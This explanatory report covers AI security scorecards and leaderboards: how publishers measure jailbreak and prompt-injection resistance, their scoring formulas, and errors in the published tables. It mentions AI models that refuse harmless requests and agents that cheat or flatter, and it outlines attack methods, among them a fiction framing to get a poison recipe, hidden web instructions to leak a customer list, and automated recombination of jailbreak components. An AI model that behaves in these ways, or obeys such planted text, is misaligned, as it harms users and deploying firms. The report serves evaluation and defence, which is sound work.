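# AI security scorecards: how they are made, who pays for them, and whether they improve safety

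## What is an AI security scorecard, and who publishes one?

An AI security scorecard is a published score, grade or ranking that compares AI models by how well they resist attack or refuse harmful requests. A scorecard that lists models in rank order is also called a leaderboard. Most scorecards cover large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and the software agents that companies now use to read email, search databases and write code. Security companies, benchmarking firms and nonprofits produce scorecards and usually post them publicly online.

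A company choosing a model for its customer-service assistant might start with F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, monthly tables from the research arm of F5, which sells network and AI security products. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 98.01 in August 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 65.35 in June, with higher scores being better. The two never appear in the same table because each table shows only ten models, but in June GPT-5.5 trailed the leader, Claude Haiku 4.5, by 28 points. These scores are not the percentage of attacks each model stops, and interpreting them requires some vocabulary.

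### What the testers measure

Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon, and many also add filters. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. For example, a user who is refused a recipe for poison might ask for a scene in a novel and get the recipe as dialogue. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions planted in material it reads. An assistant summarising a supplier's web page could find a hidden instruction to send the customer list to an outside address, and follow it. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection, so how much each matters depends on the buyer. A firm that gives an assistant only to its own trusted staff has less to fear from jailbreaks than from prompt injections in web pages.

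The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted attacks that succeed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI testing company Gray Swan, includes the totals from a November 2026 contest in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and succeeded 157,308 times, an ASR of 2.8%. Some publishers prefer the resistance rate, which is 100% minus the ASR. Here it would be 97.2%, which sounds much more reassuring. About one in four contestants (1,179) succeeded at least once, which neither rate shows.

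F5 has a different objection to the ASR, that it counts all successful attacks equally. *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* (2025) compares this to treating a defeated bicycle lock and compromised nuclear launch codes as equal. F5's own index, CASI, therefore also reflects how hard an attacker had to work, so a score of 98 does not mean that 98 out of 100 attacks failed.

Attacks can also be single-turn, delivered in one message, or multi-turn, where the attacker adapts over several. For example, a fraudster might pose as a new accounts clerk, ask some innocent questions about invoice layouts, and only then ask the model to swap in different bank details. Real attackers can keep trying, so single-turn tests leave out much of what a deployed model will face. SiliconANGLE (2026), in an article on a study of 15 models by the networking and security company Cisco, reported that most AI developers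 publish single-turn scores. It added that the European Union's AI Act and the main US risk-management framework for AI both call for tests against attack but don't specify how many turns those tests should cover.

A judge decides whether each attack worked. The judge may be a person but is usually another AI model, because a large test can run to hundreds of thousands of prompts. The decision is often debatable. For example, a model asked for a scam email might reply with a stern warning and half a usable template, and the judge must count that as either a success or a failure.

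Scorecards also differ in whether the model they test includes guardrails. A guardrail is a filter or monitor around a model, often a separate product, such as one that scans replies and blanks out anything that looks like a card number. Cisco tests models without added guardrails, and Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley, who announced its leaderboard, defend this as a fair baseline for comparing developers. They concede that some cloud services apply filters a tester cannot switch off, so a result may reflect both the model's own resistance and the host's filters. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, with whatever protection it includes, but runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without safety filters (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). It reasons that a motivated attacker would encounter each kind of model in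 that state. This approach is sensible for measuring what an attacker can get hold of, but less helpful to a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind good filters.

Models can also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. For example, a model might refuse to tell a nurse the maximum safe dose of a painkiller because the question resembles one about overdosing. Artificial Analysis points out that a model that refused everything would top any ranking based on refusals alone, so the firm tests models on both harmful and harmless requests and marks them down for refusing the harmless ones.

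### Why buyers want a score

A buyer can judge a model's writing or coding in an afternoon, but usually has to rely on someone else's test to judge its security. Finding the weak points before purchase requires skilled, patient attacks on the model, and few companies employ people who can carry them out. After purchase, a year without a known incident may mean that the model withstood attacks or only that nobody tried, and a successful prompt injection can send data out of a company without leaving any sign that the company would notice.

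Developers can test their own models, but they have tended to choose their own tests. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained that developers who reported safety results used a narrow and idiosyncratic set of benchmarks. They cited a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. Outside testing was often no more useful to a buyer. Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body, had published results for five models without naming them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI complained that developers usually compared a new model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which shows whether the model has improved but not how it compares with a competitor's.

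Both buyers and sellers describe the gap. Sima (2025), in *Announcing RiskRubric.ai*, described corporate security chiefs whose approvals had become a bottleneck and whose risk decisions were turning into guesswork. Zabihi (2025), in *Introducing Lamb-Bench*, wrote as a seller that start-ups offering AI products to large companies faced questions about prompt injection and leaked customer data, had no accepted way to answer them, and had deals stall on security questionnaires. Both men were launching a scorecard, so they had a reason to find a need for one. Still, it is significant that sellers complain as well as buyers, since a seller with a secure product loses out if it can't prove the product is secure.

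Models may now differ most in security. According to F5 (2026), the latest flagship models in July 2026 had average capability scores between roughly 38 and 53 percent, while their CASI scores ranged from 16.25 to 93.08. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two scales measure different things and their ranges can't be compared directly. But a buyer choosing among models of similar ability and price will look for some other way to decide.

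### The publishers, in order of appearance

In November 2024, Kaiyom and colleagues at Stanford published HELM Safety, an academic forerunner of AI security scorecards. They tested 24 models on five existing benchmarks covering harms such as violence, fraud and harassment. Their stated aim was standard public reporting.

Commercial scorecards began on 26 February 2025, when CalypsoAI, an Irish start-up selling tools to test and filter language models, ranked a dozen models. SiliconANGLE's *CalypsoAI launches cybersecurity leaderboard for AI models* (2025) reported that the company tested them with its own flagship product. By July, CalypsoAI (2025) was calling its monthly table the first ranking of AI models based on real-world security testing. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as real-world testing, since Stanford had evaluated twice as many models some months earlier.

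One-off audits were appearing at about the same time, but their results go out of date quickly. In March 2025 the British testing firm Holistic AI gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet a perfect score, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most secure model yet* (2025) reported. By December newer models had overtaken it, and F5 Labs, using a different test, ranked it ninth with a score of 79.99.

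The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit industry body, announced RiskRubric on 4 August 2025. It gave more than 40 models a letter grade from A to F and a separate mark in each of six categories, refreshed monthly. F5 bought CalypsoAI and introduced its own version of the CASI leaderboard on 29 September 2025. On 11 November the start-up Superagent launched Lamb-Bench, in which an AI attacks an ordinary assistant built on the model being tested. Lamb-Bench covered 24 models at launch. Publishers disagree about what counts as safety, and Superagent included factual accuracy in its "safety score".

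Cisco announced its LLM Security Leaderboard (LLM stands for large language model) on 23 March 2026 at the RSA Conference, a large security-industry gathering in San Francisco, alongside new products for protecting AI agents (Cisco, 2026). FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard came out on 29 July. It covered only four models and estimated, in dollars, what it would cost an attacker to find a jailbreak that works reliably across a whole field of harmful requests, such as those about chemical weapons. FAR.AI scored a developer's defences as a whole, including filters and monitors as well as the model's training.

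Two more scorecards came out on 1 December 2026. One was Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker. Faisal (2026) reported its launch two days later in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The tracker gathers 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. Some of the tests cover jailbreaks and prompt injection, and others cover whether agents cheat on their tasks or flatter their users. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks itself and keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in training data.

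The other was the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own. For now it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out matters of judgment such as bias. The firm published it with a list of risks drawn up with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from two dozen other organisations. Those organisations include Cisco and Gray Swan, which also publish scorecards. NVIDIA and Microsoft develop models that appear on scorecards.

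Publishers offer these scores to help organisations choose a model, but they caution, outside the rankings themselves, that a good score does not guarantee safety. Sambamoorthy and colleagues invite organisations to compare models side by side before deciding what to deploy. In a disclaimer under the same announcement, Cisco makes users solely responsible for their own assessment and does not guarantee that any evaluated model is "safe, secure, or fit for your ...". FAR.AI calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" because a model that withstood its attacks might fall to others, including some that FAR.AI deliberately held back.

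### Scoring a model and grading a company

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index is easily confused with the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The institute grades companies. For the Summer 2026 edition, seven experts assessed nine developers on 37 indicators, using policy documents, research, benchmark results and the companies' survey answers. The indicators cover areas such as governance, information sharing, and work to prevent a loss of control over far more capable systems. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) converts the experts' averaged marks into letter grades on the American school scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

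No company did better than a C+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports scores of 2.66 for Anthropic, 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind, with Fs for xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any individual model performs in use. The two kinds of assessment do overlap, because the experts consider benchmark results among other evidence, and one of RiskRubric's six headings, transparency, depends on what a developer discloses about its data and training.

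Even so, a company can get a poor grade while one of its models scores well. xAI, which makes the Grok models, got an F from the institute's panel in July 2026. Three months earlier, F5 Labs had ranked Grok 4.20 sixth on its leaderboard with a score of 89.61, though it said it could not tell whether the improvement over earlier versions was permanent or came from rewritten standing instructions. In July, another version, Grok 4.3, scored 16.25, the lowest in F5's range. F5's scores show a difference between the two models that xAI's company-wide grade cannot, but they don't measure how xAI prepares for a serious failure.

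## How is a score calculated?

To produce a score, a publisher chooses what to attack, attacks it, has a judge decide which attempts worked, and combines those decisions into one number. Publishers differ most in the last step. Gray Swan mainly counts successes, while F5 adjusts for how hard the attacker had to work and FAR.AI estimates a price in dollars. Two models with the same number of failures can therefore get quite different scores, depending on the publisher's method.

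### Counting successful attacks

Gray Swan's benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons report the chance of a break, its term for a successful attack, within one attempt, so lower scores are better. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, scored 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, from the same week, scored 5.7% and 6.2%. Both benchmarks cover 54 models and mix single-turn with multi-turn attacks. Gray Swan publishes one report per model listing every result, so buyers have to decide which rates matter.

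Many of the attacks come from public contests. Gray Swan has run 19 since September 2024, paying out more than $1 million in prizes and keeping the models anonymous during each contest. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the relaunched version offers another $300,000. Paying people to attack models is expensive, but they think of attacks that a fixed list of prompts would not contain.

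A break rate per attempt looks small, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same chance p of working, and no attempt affected the next, the chance of at least one break in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The November 2026 contest had an average break rate of 2.8%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one break after about 25 attempts. Reaching the same chance would take about 230 attempts against the toughest model, GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3%), and six against the weakest, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%).

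Real attempts are less regular than this. Contestants sent about 1,260 messages each on average. If each message had a 2.8% chance of succeeding, almost anyone who sent that many would have succeeded at least once, but only about a quarter of contestants did. Some probably gave up after a few messages, but those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each, so the success rate depends a lot on who is attacking. A contest that drew more experts would probably produce a higher rate against the same models.

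The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In the contest figures, Gray Swan counts each message a contestant sends as one attempt, so someone who chats innocently for nine messages and gets the forbidden answer on the tenth has a break rate of 10%. A publisher that counted whole conversations would record one attempt and one success, a rate of 100%. Readers therefore can't tell which test was harder by comparing a Gray Swan contest rate with another publisher's multi-turn rate.

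### Averaging single-turn and multi-turn results

Cisco gives each model a single score. According to Sambamoorthy and colleagues, it is the average of the model's single-turn and multi-turn resistance rates, weighted equally. Cisco rates scores as Excellent (85 to 100%), Good (70 to 84%), Fair (50 to 69%) or Poor (below 50%).

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), Cisco's report on 15 closed models, describes the tests behind such figures. Each model faced 2,006 single-turn prompts and about 466 multi-turn attacks, for a total of 6,986 multi-turn attacks across all the models. In the multi-turn attacks, the attacker adapted by, for example, adopting a persona or rewording a refused request. Every attack counted as either a success or a failure. The labels came from an earlier stage of Cisco's work that combined automated and human review, and Conley and Chang did not judge the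 replies again.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a single-turn ASR of 2.74% and a multi-turn ASR of 24.68%. Cisco's formula gives:

- Single-turn resistance: 100 − 2.74 = 97.26
- Multi-turn resistance: 100 − 24.68 = 75.32
- Combined score: (97.26 + 75.32) ÷ 2 = 86.29

That score is rated Excellent, even though about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks succeeded. A model that resisted every single-turn attack could fail against 30% of multi-turn attacks and still score 85. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scores 54.3, rated Fair, with a multi-turn ASR of 73.35%. "Fair" is a generous label for a model that fails against nearly three in four multi-turn attacks. Cisco shows the single-turn and multi-turn rates in each model's entry, and a company deploying a public chatbot should look there first.

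The bands also suggest more precision than the tests can support. For an ASR of p measured over n attacks, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

GPT-5.4's margin of error is about 3.9 percentage points on the multi-turn test, which had 466 attacks, but only 0.7 points on the single-turn test, because that test was larger. Its combined score of 86.29 therefore has a margin of roughly two points either way, so the true score could be below 85, in the Good band. Results for narrower categories are less certain. In the multi-turn test, most combinations of a model and a topic had only five attacks, so one more success would change the rate by 20 points. Conley and Chang warn against drawing conclusions about individual models from such small numbers.

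The score also depends on which of a model's settings Cisco tests. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast can reason through a problem before answering, and customers can switch this reasoning on or off. With it on, the model's ASRs were 23.98% single-turn and 43.47% multi-turn, and their average gives a score of 66.3, or Fair. With it off, the ASRs were 34.15% and 88.30%, and the score falls to 38.8, or Poor. The higher score therefore doesn't apply to a buyer who turns reasoning off to save money or time.

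Cisco's researchers chose some prompts for their high success rates, so an attack success rate (ASR) of 25% does not mean that a quarter of real attacks will work. They also count all successes equally, so profanity counts as much against a model as violent content. Single-turn attacks most often obtained hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. F5 objected to equal counting when it compared bicycle locks with nuclear launch codes.

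### Testing harmless requests as well

The Artificial Analysis index penalises models for refusing harmless requests, which Cisco's combined score and Gray Swan's break rate would not do. It does this by matching harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type. A test of this kind might pair a request for help breaking into a company's network with one for help securing it. The harms include offensive hacking, self-harm, threats to child safety, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

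The index's four public evaluations are adapted versions of FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The firm's own evaluation, AA-Safety-Adversarial, tests whether models still refuse under common jailbreak techniques, and later versions are due to add more sophisticated ones. The firm uses the results to calculate the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers. It combines these rates in a "refusal-weighted mean", which gives refusals more weight because the harms are so serious.

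The size of that extra weight can decide which model wins. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and answers 95%. If refusals count twice as much as answers, B wins:

- A: (2 × 95 + 70) ÷ 3 = 86.7
- B: (2 × 85 + 95) ÷ 3 = 88.3

If refusals count three times as much, A wins:

- A: (3 × 95 + 70) ÷ 4 = 88.8
- B: (3 × 85 + 95) ÷ 4 = 87.5

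Neither weighting is wrong. A hospital might well prefer B, because its staff will have good reasons to ask alarming questions, while a company offering a general chatbot to teenagers might prefer A. But a single ranking applies the same weighting for both. The type of mean also affects the score. With an ordinary weighted average, a model that refused everything would still score 67 at two to one and 75 at three to one. A harmonic mean would give that model a score of zero, because it falls to zero if either rate does.

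Scale AI, the data company behind the original FORTRESS test, avoids the problem by keeping two scores. It ranks models by an Average Risk Score, which measures how readily they produce harmful content, and prints an Over-Refusal Score in brackets beside it. Lower is better for both. Scale AI abbreviates its risk score to ARS, but F5 uses the same abbreviation for its Agentic Resistance Score, where higher is better. A buyer therefore can't interpret an "ARS of 90" without knowing which company's score it is.

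FORTRESS scoring is also more careful than a simple pass or fail. Scale AI writes a separate marking guide for each request, and a panel of AI models uses it to assess the reply. This helps with awkward cases such as the half-finished scam email, because the guide can include a check on whether the template would work.

### Turning six marks into a letter

RiskRubric assesses a wider range of qualities than the other scorecards. The Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) lists six dimensions: transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. The alliance runs the scheme with three AI security companies, Harmonic, Haize Labs and Noma. It describes the assessments as automated and "expert-verified", and promises daily scoring, whereas the launch announcement mentioned monthly updates.

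A developer can raise its transparency mark by publishing more about its training data, without making its model any harder to attack. Counting transparency is reasonable in a general risk assessment, since a buyer may have good reasons to want the information. But a RiskRubric grade and a Cisco score measure different things, so a model could do well on one and badly on the other without either being wrong.

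The public summary names the six dimensions but gives no weights for them, and the rule for combining them can greatly change a grade. A model that scored 90 out of 100 on five dimensions and 50 on security would have a plain average of 83, which is a B on the usual American school scale. If security counted for half the grade and the other five dimensions shared the rest, the model would get 70, a C. If the grade could be no higher than the lowest mark, the model would fail. Security specialists often favour this last rule because they expect attackers to target the weakest point. For a buyer who cares mainly about attacks, the security mark is more useful than the overall grade.

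### Allowing for the attacker's effort

F5 bases its CASI score on the idea that the easiest successful attack on a model matters more than the number of attacks that succeed. It calls this easiest attack the Defensive Breaking Point, which it defines as the path of least resistance and the minimum computing resources needed to succeed. CASI also accounts for how severe each successful attack is and how complex it had to be.

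Suppose two models each fail against 5 of 100 attacks. The first fails only against elaborate attacks that take an expert several stages to build, while the second fails when someone simply asks twice. Both have an ASR of 5%, but almost anyone could break the second model, so CASI should give it a lower score. This seems right to me in principle for most buyers, since attackers don't choose their methods at random.

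F5 lists the factors in CASI but gives no formula for combining them. Each month it adds more than 10,000 new attack prompts, and AI agents now do most of the work. According to F5 Labs, in August 2025 a team of agents reviewed over 3,000 online publications and picked out 300 possible types of attack. The agents proposed 20 of these to human researchers for approval, then wrote 10,000 prompts, adjusting them to suit different models. Average scores fell by 12.5% that month, so a CASI score is meaningful only when compared with others from the same month.

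F5's other score, ARS, measures what happens when AI agents attack a whole system built on the model. The agents try to extract personal data from connected databases, work out how the system is put together, and get the model to break its instructions. F5 scores the result from 0 to 100 under three headings:

- **Required sophistication** is the least ingenuity an attacker needs to get in.
- **Defensive endurance** is how long the system holds out against an attacker who keeps adapting.
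- **Counter-intelligence** is how much an attacker learns from failing. For example, a refusal that explains which word set off the filter tells the attacker which word to avoid.

The last of these is unusual, since most tests count every failed attack as a full success for the defender. ARS is more relevant to a company building an agent that can search its customer records, and CASI to one building a simple chatbot. The same number can mean different things on the two scales. In August 2026, GPT-5.4 Mini scored about 92 on both, which placed it first in the ARS table and seventh in the CASI table.

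### F5's "ratio" and "cost"

F5 lists a Risk-to-Performance Ratio (RTP) and a Cost of Security (CoS) beside each score. F5 says that RTP gives insight into the trade-off between safety and performance, and that CoS relates the cost of running a model to its CASI score. It publishes no formula for either, but the tables contain enough numbers to work out the likely formulas.

Most of the published RTP figures fit this formula:

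RTP = 0.6 × (CASI ÷ 100) + 0.4 × performance

In August 2026, F5 Labs gave Claude Fable 5 a CASI score of 98.01 and a performance score of 59.9%. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.9801 + 0.4 × 0.599 = 0.828, and F5 published an RTP of 0.83. The same formula reproduces the other nine RTPs in that month's CASI table, and all ten in the ARS table when ARS replaces CASI in the calculation.

RTP appears to be a weighted average of security and capability. Higher is better, although the name suggests risk divided by performance, where lower would be better. A more capable model can therefore make up for weaker security. MiniMax M3 had the lowest CASI score in the August table, 89.79, but its RTP of 0.72 was higher than the 0.68 of Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 97.40 on CASI.

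Security has the larger weight in the formula, but capability accounts for most of the differences in RTP between the models in the August table. Their CASI scores were only about 8 points apart, which can change RTP by 0.05, while their performance scores were 43 points apart, which can change it by 0.17.

The performance figure comes from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of ability and changes from time to time. One version came out in January and another in October 2026, after F5's August table. The October version gives office work, coding, science and general questions a quarter of the weight each (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Between January and August, F5's performance score for Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 41.7% to 23.7%, probably because the index changed. The model's CASI score rose slightly over the same period, but its RTP fell from 0.74 to 0.68.

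The Cost of Security fits an even simpler formula:

CoS = (input price + output price) ÷ (CASI ÷ 100)

The prices are what a developer charges per million tokens, the small chunks of text used for billing. Claude Fable 5's CoS of 61.22 implies a combined price of $60, since 60 ÷ 0.9801 = 61.22. Claude Haiku 4.5's CoS of 6.16 implies $6, which matches the sum of Anthropic's list prices, $1 for input and $5 for output.

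If the formula is right, a model's "Cost of Security" (CoS) is its whole price plus a small markup for an imperfect score, although the name suggests only the extra a buyer pays for security. For Fable 5, the markup is $1.22. Across the August table, markups ranged from 2% to 11% while implied prices ranged from $1.45 to $60, so differences in CoS mostly reflect differences in price. CoS can also rise as a model becomes more secure. Between June and July 2026, GPT-5.5's CASI score rose by 13 points, but its CoS went from 15.30 to 44.60 because the price implied by the formula rose from $10 to $35. Either OpenAI had raised its price or F5 had changed the price it used.

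Both formulas are inferences from the tables, and some rows do not fit them:

- In December 2025, GPT-5.1 had a printed RTP of 0.65, where the formula gives 0.76. The printed figure does fit the performance score that F5 listed a month later.
- In May 2026, Qwen3.5-397B had an RTP of 0.77 in the CASI table, where the formula gives 0.71.
- In September 2025, GPT-5 had a CoS of 0.58 in the ARS table, where the formula gives about 14.6. The row has the same performance score as the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and 0.58 fits that model's price, so someone may have copied the wrong figures.
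- Most RTPs from before July 2025 do not fit. CalypsoAI, which ran the leaderboard then, changed its measure of performance that month and may have changed the formula as well.

The labels seem to have confused F5 too. In its November 2025 commentary, F5 gave Claude Haiku 4.5's price as "$0.74/M tokens", but 0.74 was the model's RTP, and its CoS was 6.26. Buyers would do better to ignore both columns and compare the security score, capability score and price themselves.

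### Estimating the price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's dollar figure is the estimated cost of finding a "universal jailbreak", a method that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compares such a jailbreak to a reusable key. An attacker can use it to ask many questions, which is more dangerous than getting one answer by luck.

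FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks down into basic components and built a toolkit that recombines them automatically. FAR.AI then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak for each. As a simplified example with invented numbers, if each combination costs 50 cents to test and one in a hundred is universal, an attacker should expect to spend about $50.

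The results, published in July 2026, varied widely. Developing an attack that worked in every field FAR.AI tested cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and an attack for hacking alone cost $24. An attack on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for these two models, some made from components that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000. All the weaknesses it found were to known types of attack that already have defences.

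The dollar cost of finding a working attack gives buyers information that a percentage cannot. An attack success rate (ASR) of 5% might mean that any attack has a one-in-twenty chance of getting through, or that one method in twenty works nearly every time. In the second case, an attacker only has to find that method once. Buyers can also compare the cost of finding it with the money an attacker is likely to have. Almost anyone could afford $58, while $14,000 would deter a casual attacker but probably not a criminal gang or a government.

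The cost estimates are rough. For the two strongest models, $14,000 is an estimated minimum, so the true cost could be $15,000 or $15 million, and the results don't show which model is safer. The estimates also assume that the attacker does little beyond running the toolkit, but FAR.AI found that expertise could increase the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. The estimates probably include what the developer charges for using the model. If so, a price cut would make the model look easier to break even if its defences hadn't changed.

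The three-quarters threshold also excludes a method that works on 70% of requests, or one that obtains a single, very dangerous answer. Gray Swan's break rate would count both. A rate per attempt is the better guide for a company worried about an embarrassing screenshot, because one break may be enough to do the damage. The price of a universal jailbreak is more useful to someone worried about a sustained attempt to build a weapon.

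### The six scorecards compared

| Scorecard | What the publisher tests | How it tests | Final result | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, Frontier Hazard Tracker | Models and agents, on separate benchmarks | Private test items, with attacks from paid public contests | For misuse, the chance of a break per attempt | Lower |
| Cisco, LLM Security Leaderboard | Bare models | Single-turn prompts and adaptive multi-turn attacks | Average of two resistance rates, with a band from Poor to Excellent | Higher |
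| Artificial Analysis Safety Index | Closed models through the developer's service; open-weight models without safety filters | Harmful and harmless requests from five evaluations | Mean of refusals and harmless requests answered, favouring refusals | Higher |
| RiskRubric | Publicly available models | Automated assessment on six dimensions, with expert checks | Letter grade from A to F | Closer to A |
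| F5, CASI and ARS | Models (CASI) and systems built on them (ARS) | Over 10,000 new prompts a month (CASI) and AI attack agents (ARS) | Two scores that reflect the attacker's effort | Higher |
| FAR.AI, AI Security Leaderboard | A developer's defences as a whole | Automatic recombination of known jailbreak techniques | Estimated cost in dollars of finding a universal jailbreak | Higher |

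## Can an outsider check a score?

Readers can work out F5's likely formulas for RTP and CoS from its tables, but they can't recalculate any CASI score without the prompts, the models' replies and F5's method for marking them. Brundage (2026), writing about audits of AI developers, warns that outsiders lack reliable ways to check developers' safety claims. Scorecards should help with that, but buyers who rely on them also need a way to check the publisher's claims.

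### What a reader would need

To check a score, an outsider first needs the test items, or at least a fair sample of them. A bank, for example, would want to know whether a model's failures involved fraud or swearing. The outsider also needs the weights used to calculate the score, since different weights can produce different rankings from the same results.

An outsider needs more than the model's name to know what the publisher tested. In October 2025, F5 Labs gave GPT-5 Mini a performance score of 41.6% in its CASI table and 60.8% in its ARS table of the same date. The two figures may come from different reasoning settings, but the tables give only the model's name. A developer can also change a closed model without renaming it, so an outsider who repeats a test exactly may still get a different result. Open-weight models avoid this problem because a named version stays fixed.

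The judge's error rate can matter more than it seems. Suppose the judge misses a share m of successful attacks and wrongly counts a share f of failed attacks as successes. Then:

measured ASR = true ASR × (1 − m) + (1 − true ASR) × f

With m at 10% and f at 3%, a model with a true ASR of 2% gets a measured ASR of 4.7%, more than double. A model with a true ASR of 50% gets 46.5%, which makes it look slightly safer than it is. An imperfect judge therefore distorts a ranking most at the top, where a few points separate the models. Conley and Chang, in their report on closed models, defer to Cisco's separate methodology on the reliability of its labels.

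Readers also need to know how many times the publisher ran the test, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Conley and Chang warn that running their tests again could change the ranking. They report the number of attacks and a margin of error for each model, so anyone can check the arithmetic. Their largest single-turn margin, 2.11 points for Amazon's Nova Lite, is correct for 2,006 prompts.

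The multi-turn margins of error are probably too small. The usual formula treats every attack as independent, but the 6,986 multi-turn attacks took place in only 1,456 conversations, nearly five to a conversation. A model that has given in to one attack may well give in to another in the same conversation. If attacks in one conversation always succeeded or failed together, GPT-5.4's margin would be 8.6 points instead of 3.9. The true margin is probably between the two. Readers can check this only because Cisco published the number of conversations as well as the number of attacks.

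Finally, a reader needs a dated record of corrections to tell whether a score changed because the model changed or because someone fixed a mistake.

### What the publishers disclose

The table covers the publishers' announcements, reports and main leaderboard pages. A dash means that the item does not appear in those sources, though the publisher may disclose it elsewhere. Cisco, Gray Swan and FAR.AI each have a separate methodology page or technical report, and Sambamoorthy and colleagues say that Cisco's includes quality-assurance procedures.

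| Publisher | Test items | Model settings | Judge | Weights | Runs and uncertainty | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | Number of prompts; some techniques described | Given for a few models | — | Factors, but no formula | — | Old tables and monthly notes |
| Cisco | Counts and categories | No added guardrails; reasoning on or off for one model | Human and automated; no error rate | Half single-turn, half multi-turn | Margins of error in its May 2026 report | — |
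| RiskRubric | Number of prompts | — | Automated, with expert checks | Six separate marks; no weights | — | — |
| Artificial Analysis | Four adapted public evaluations and one of its own | Developer's service, or no filters for open-weight models | Not checked | Refusals count for more | Not checked | Not checked |
| Gray Swan | Private | — | — | Separate rates for each benchmark | Number of attempts in contests | Dated changelog and a link for reporting errors |
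| FAR.AI | Method described; examples in its technical report; some attacks held back | Same conditions for all four models | — | One threshold: success on over three quarters of requests | A minimum cost for the two strongest models | — |

RiskRubric uses more than 1,000 reliability prompts and 200 adversarial ones per model, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025). Those numbers show roughly how much effort is involved but would not help anyone repeat the test. Cisco's entry is the most useful for checking the calculation, and Gray Swan's is the most useful for following changes.

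### Errors in F5's archive

F5 Labs keeps its monthly tables from May 2025 to August 2026 on one page, with commentary for most months. An outsider can compare the tables and see that some are inconsistent with others, but can't tell from them whether a score is right.

The CASI table for February 2026 is identical to April's. The same ten models appear in the same order, and all 40 figures beside them match. F5 adds more than 10,000 prompts a month, so it is very unlikely that two separate tests gave the same results to two decimal places. March's figures are different. Several details suggest that February's table is the wrong one:

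- GPT-5.4 appears in February with a score of 94.36, is missing in March, when 85.82 was enough for tenth place, and returns in April.
- F5's May commentary gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a February score of 98.06. That would have put it second in the February table, which does not include it.
- The same commentary says that Claude Haiku 4.5 "swung 1.62" points, apparently between February and May. The tables show a range of 1.42. The larger figure would fit if Haiku's real February score had been 98.52 or 96.70, not 98.30.

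Someone probably copied April's table over February's. Sonnet 4.5's absence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the April and May tables leave it out too. F5 reported that it scored 98.43 in April, which would have put it first. F5 may have dropped it in favour of Sonnet 4.6, but it doesn't explain beside the tables when it removes older models, so a buyer can't assume that the ten models in a table are the ten best.

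A different problem with the ARS tables is that some scores stay the same for months. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 94.57 in all eight tables from November 2025 to June 2026, while its CASI score ranged from 93.63 to 98.32. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 87.34 in twelve tables in a row. Yet F5's *CASI Leaderboard* (2025) describes a leaderboard that covers both scores and gets new attack prompts every month, and *F5 Labs unveils monthly AI model security leaderboards* (Mitchell, 2026) also presents both rankings as monthly.

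F5 probably runs the ARS test when a model first appears and carries the score forward until it tests the model again. That would be reasonable for a slow and expensive test, but the tables don't date individual scores, so a reader can't tell from a table which results are old. Phi-4 ranked above Qwen3.5-27B in May 2026 but below it in June, because Qwen's score had risen from 87.03 to 87.68 while Phi-4's had not changed since July 2025. Old scores can also be too high. Claude Opus 4.5 led the ARS table in March 2026 with 98.05, unchanged since December, but in August its score was 88.71.

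There are also smaller errors. The August 2025 CASI table has only nine rows, and the missing one is probably Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored about 85 in both July and September. The October 2025 tables are dated November. In July 2026, F5 ranked Claude Haiku 4.5 first among all models in its commentary but Claude Sonnet 5 first in the table.

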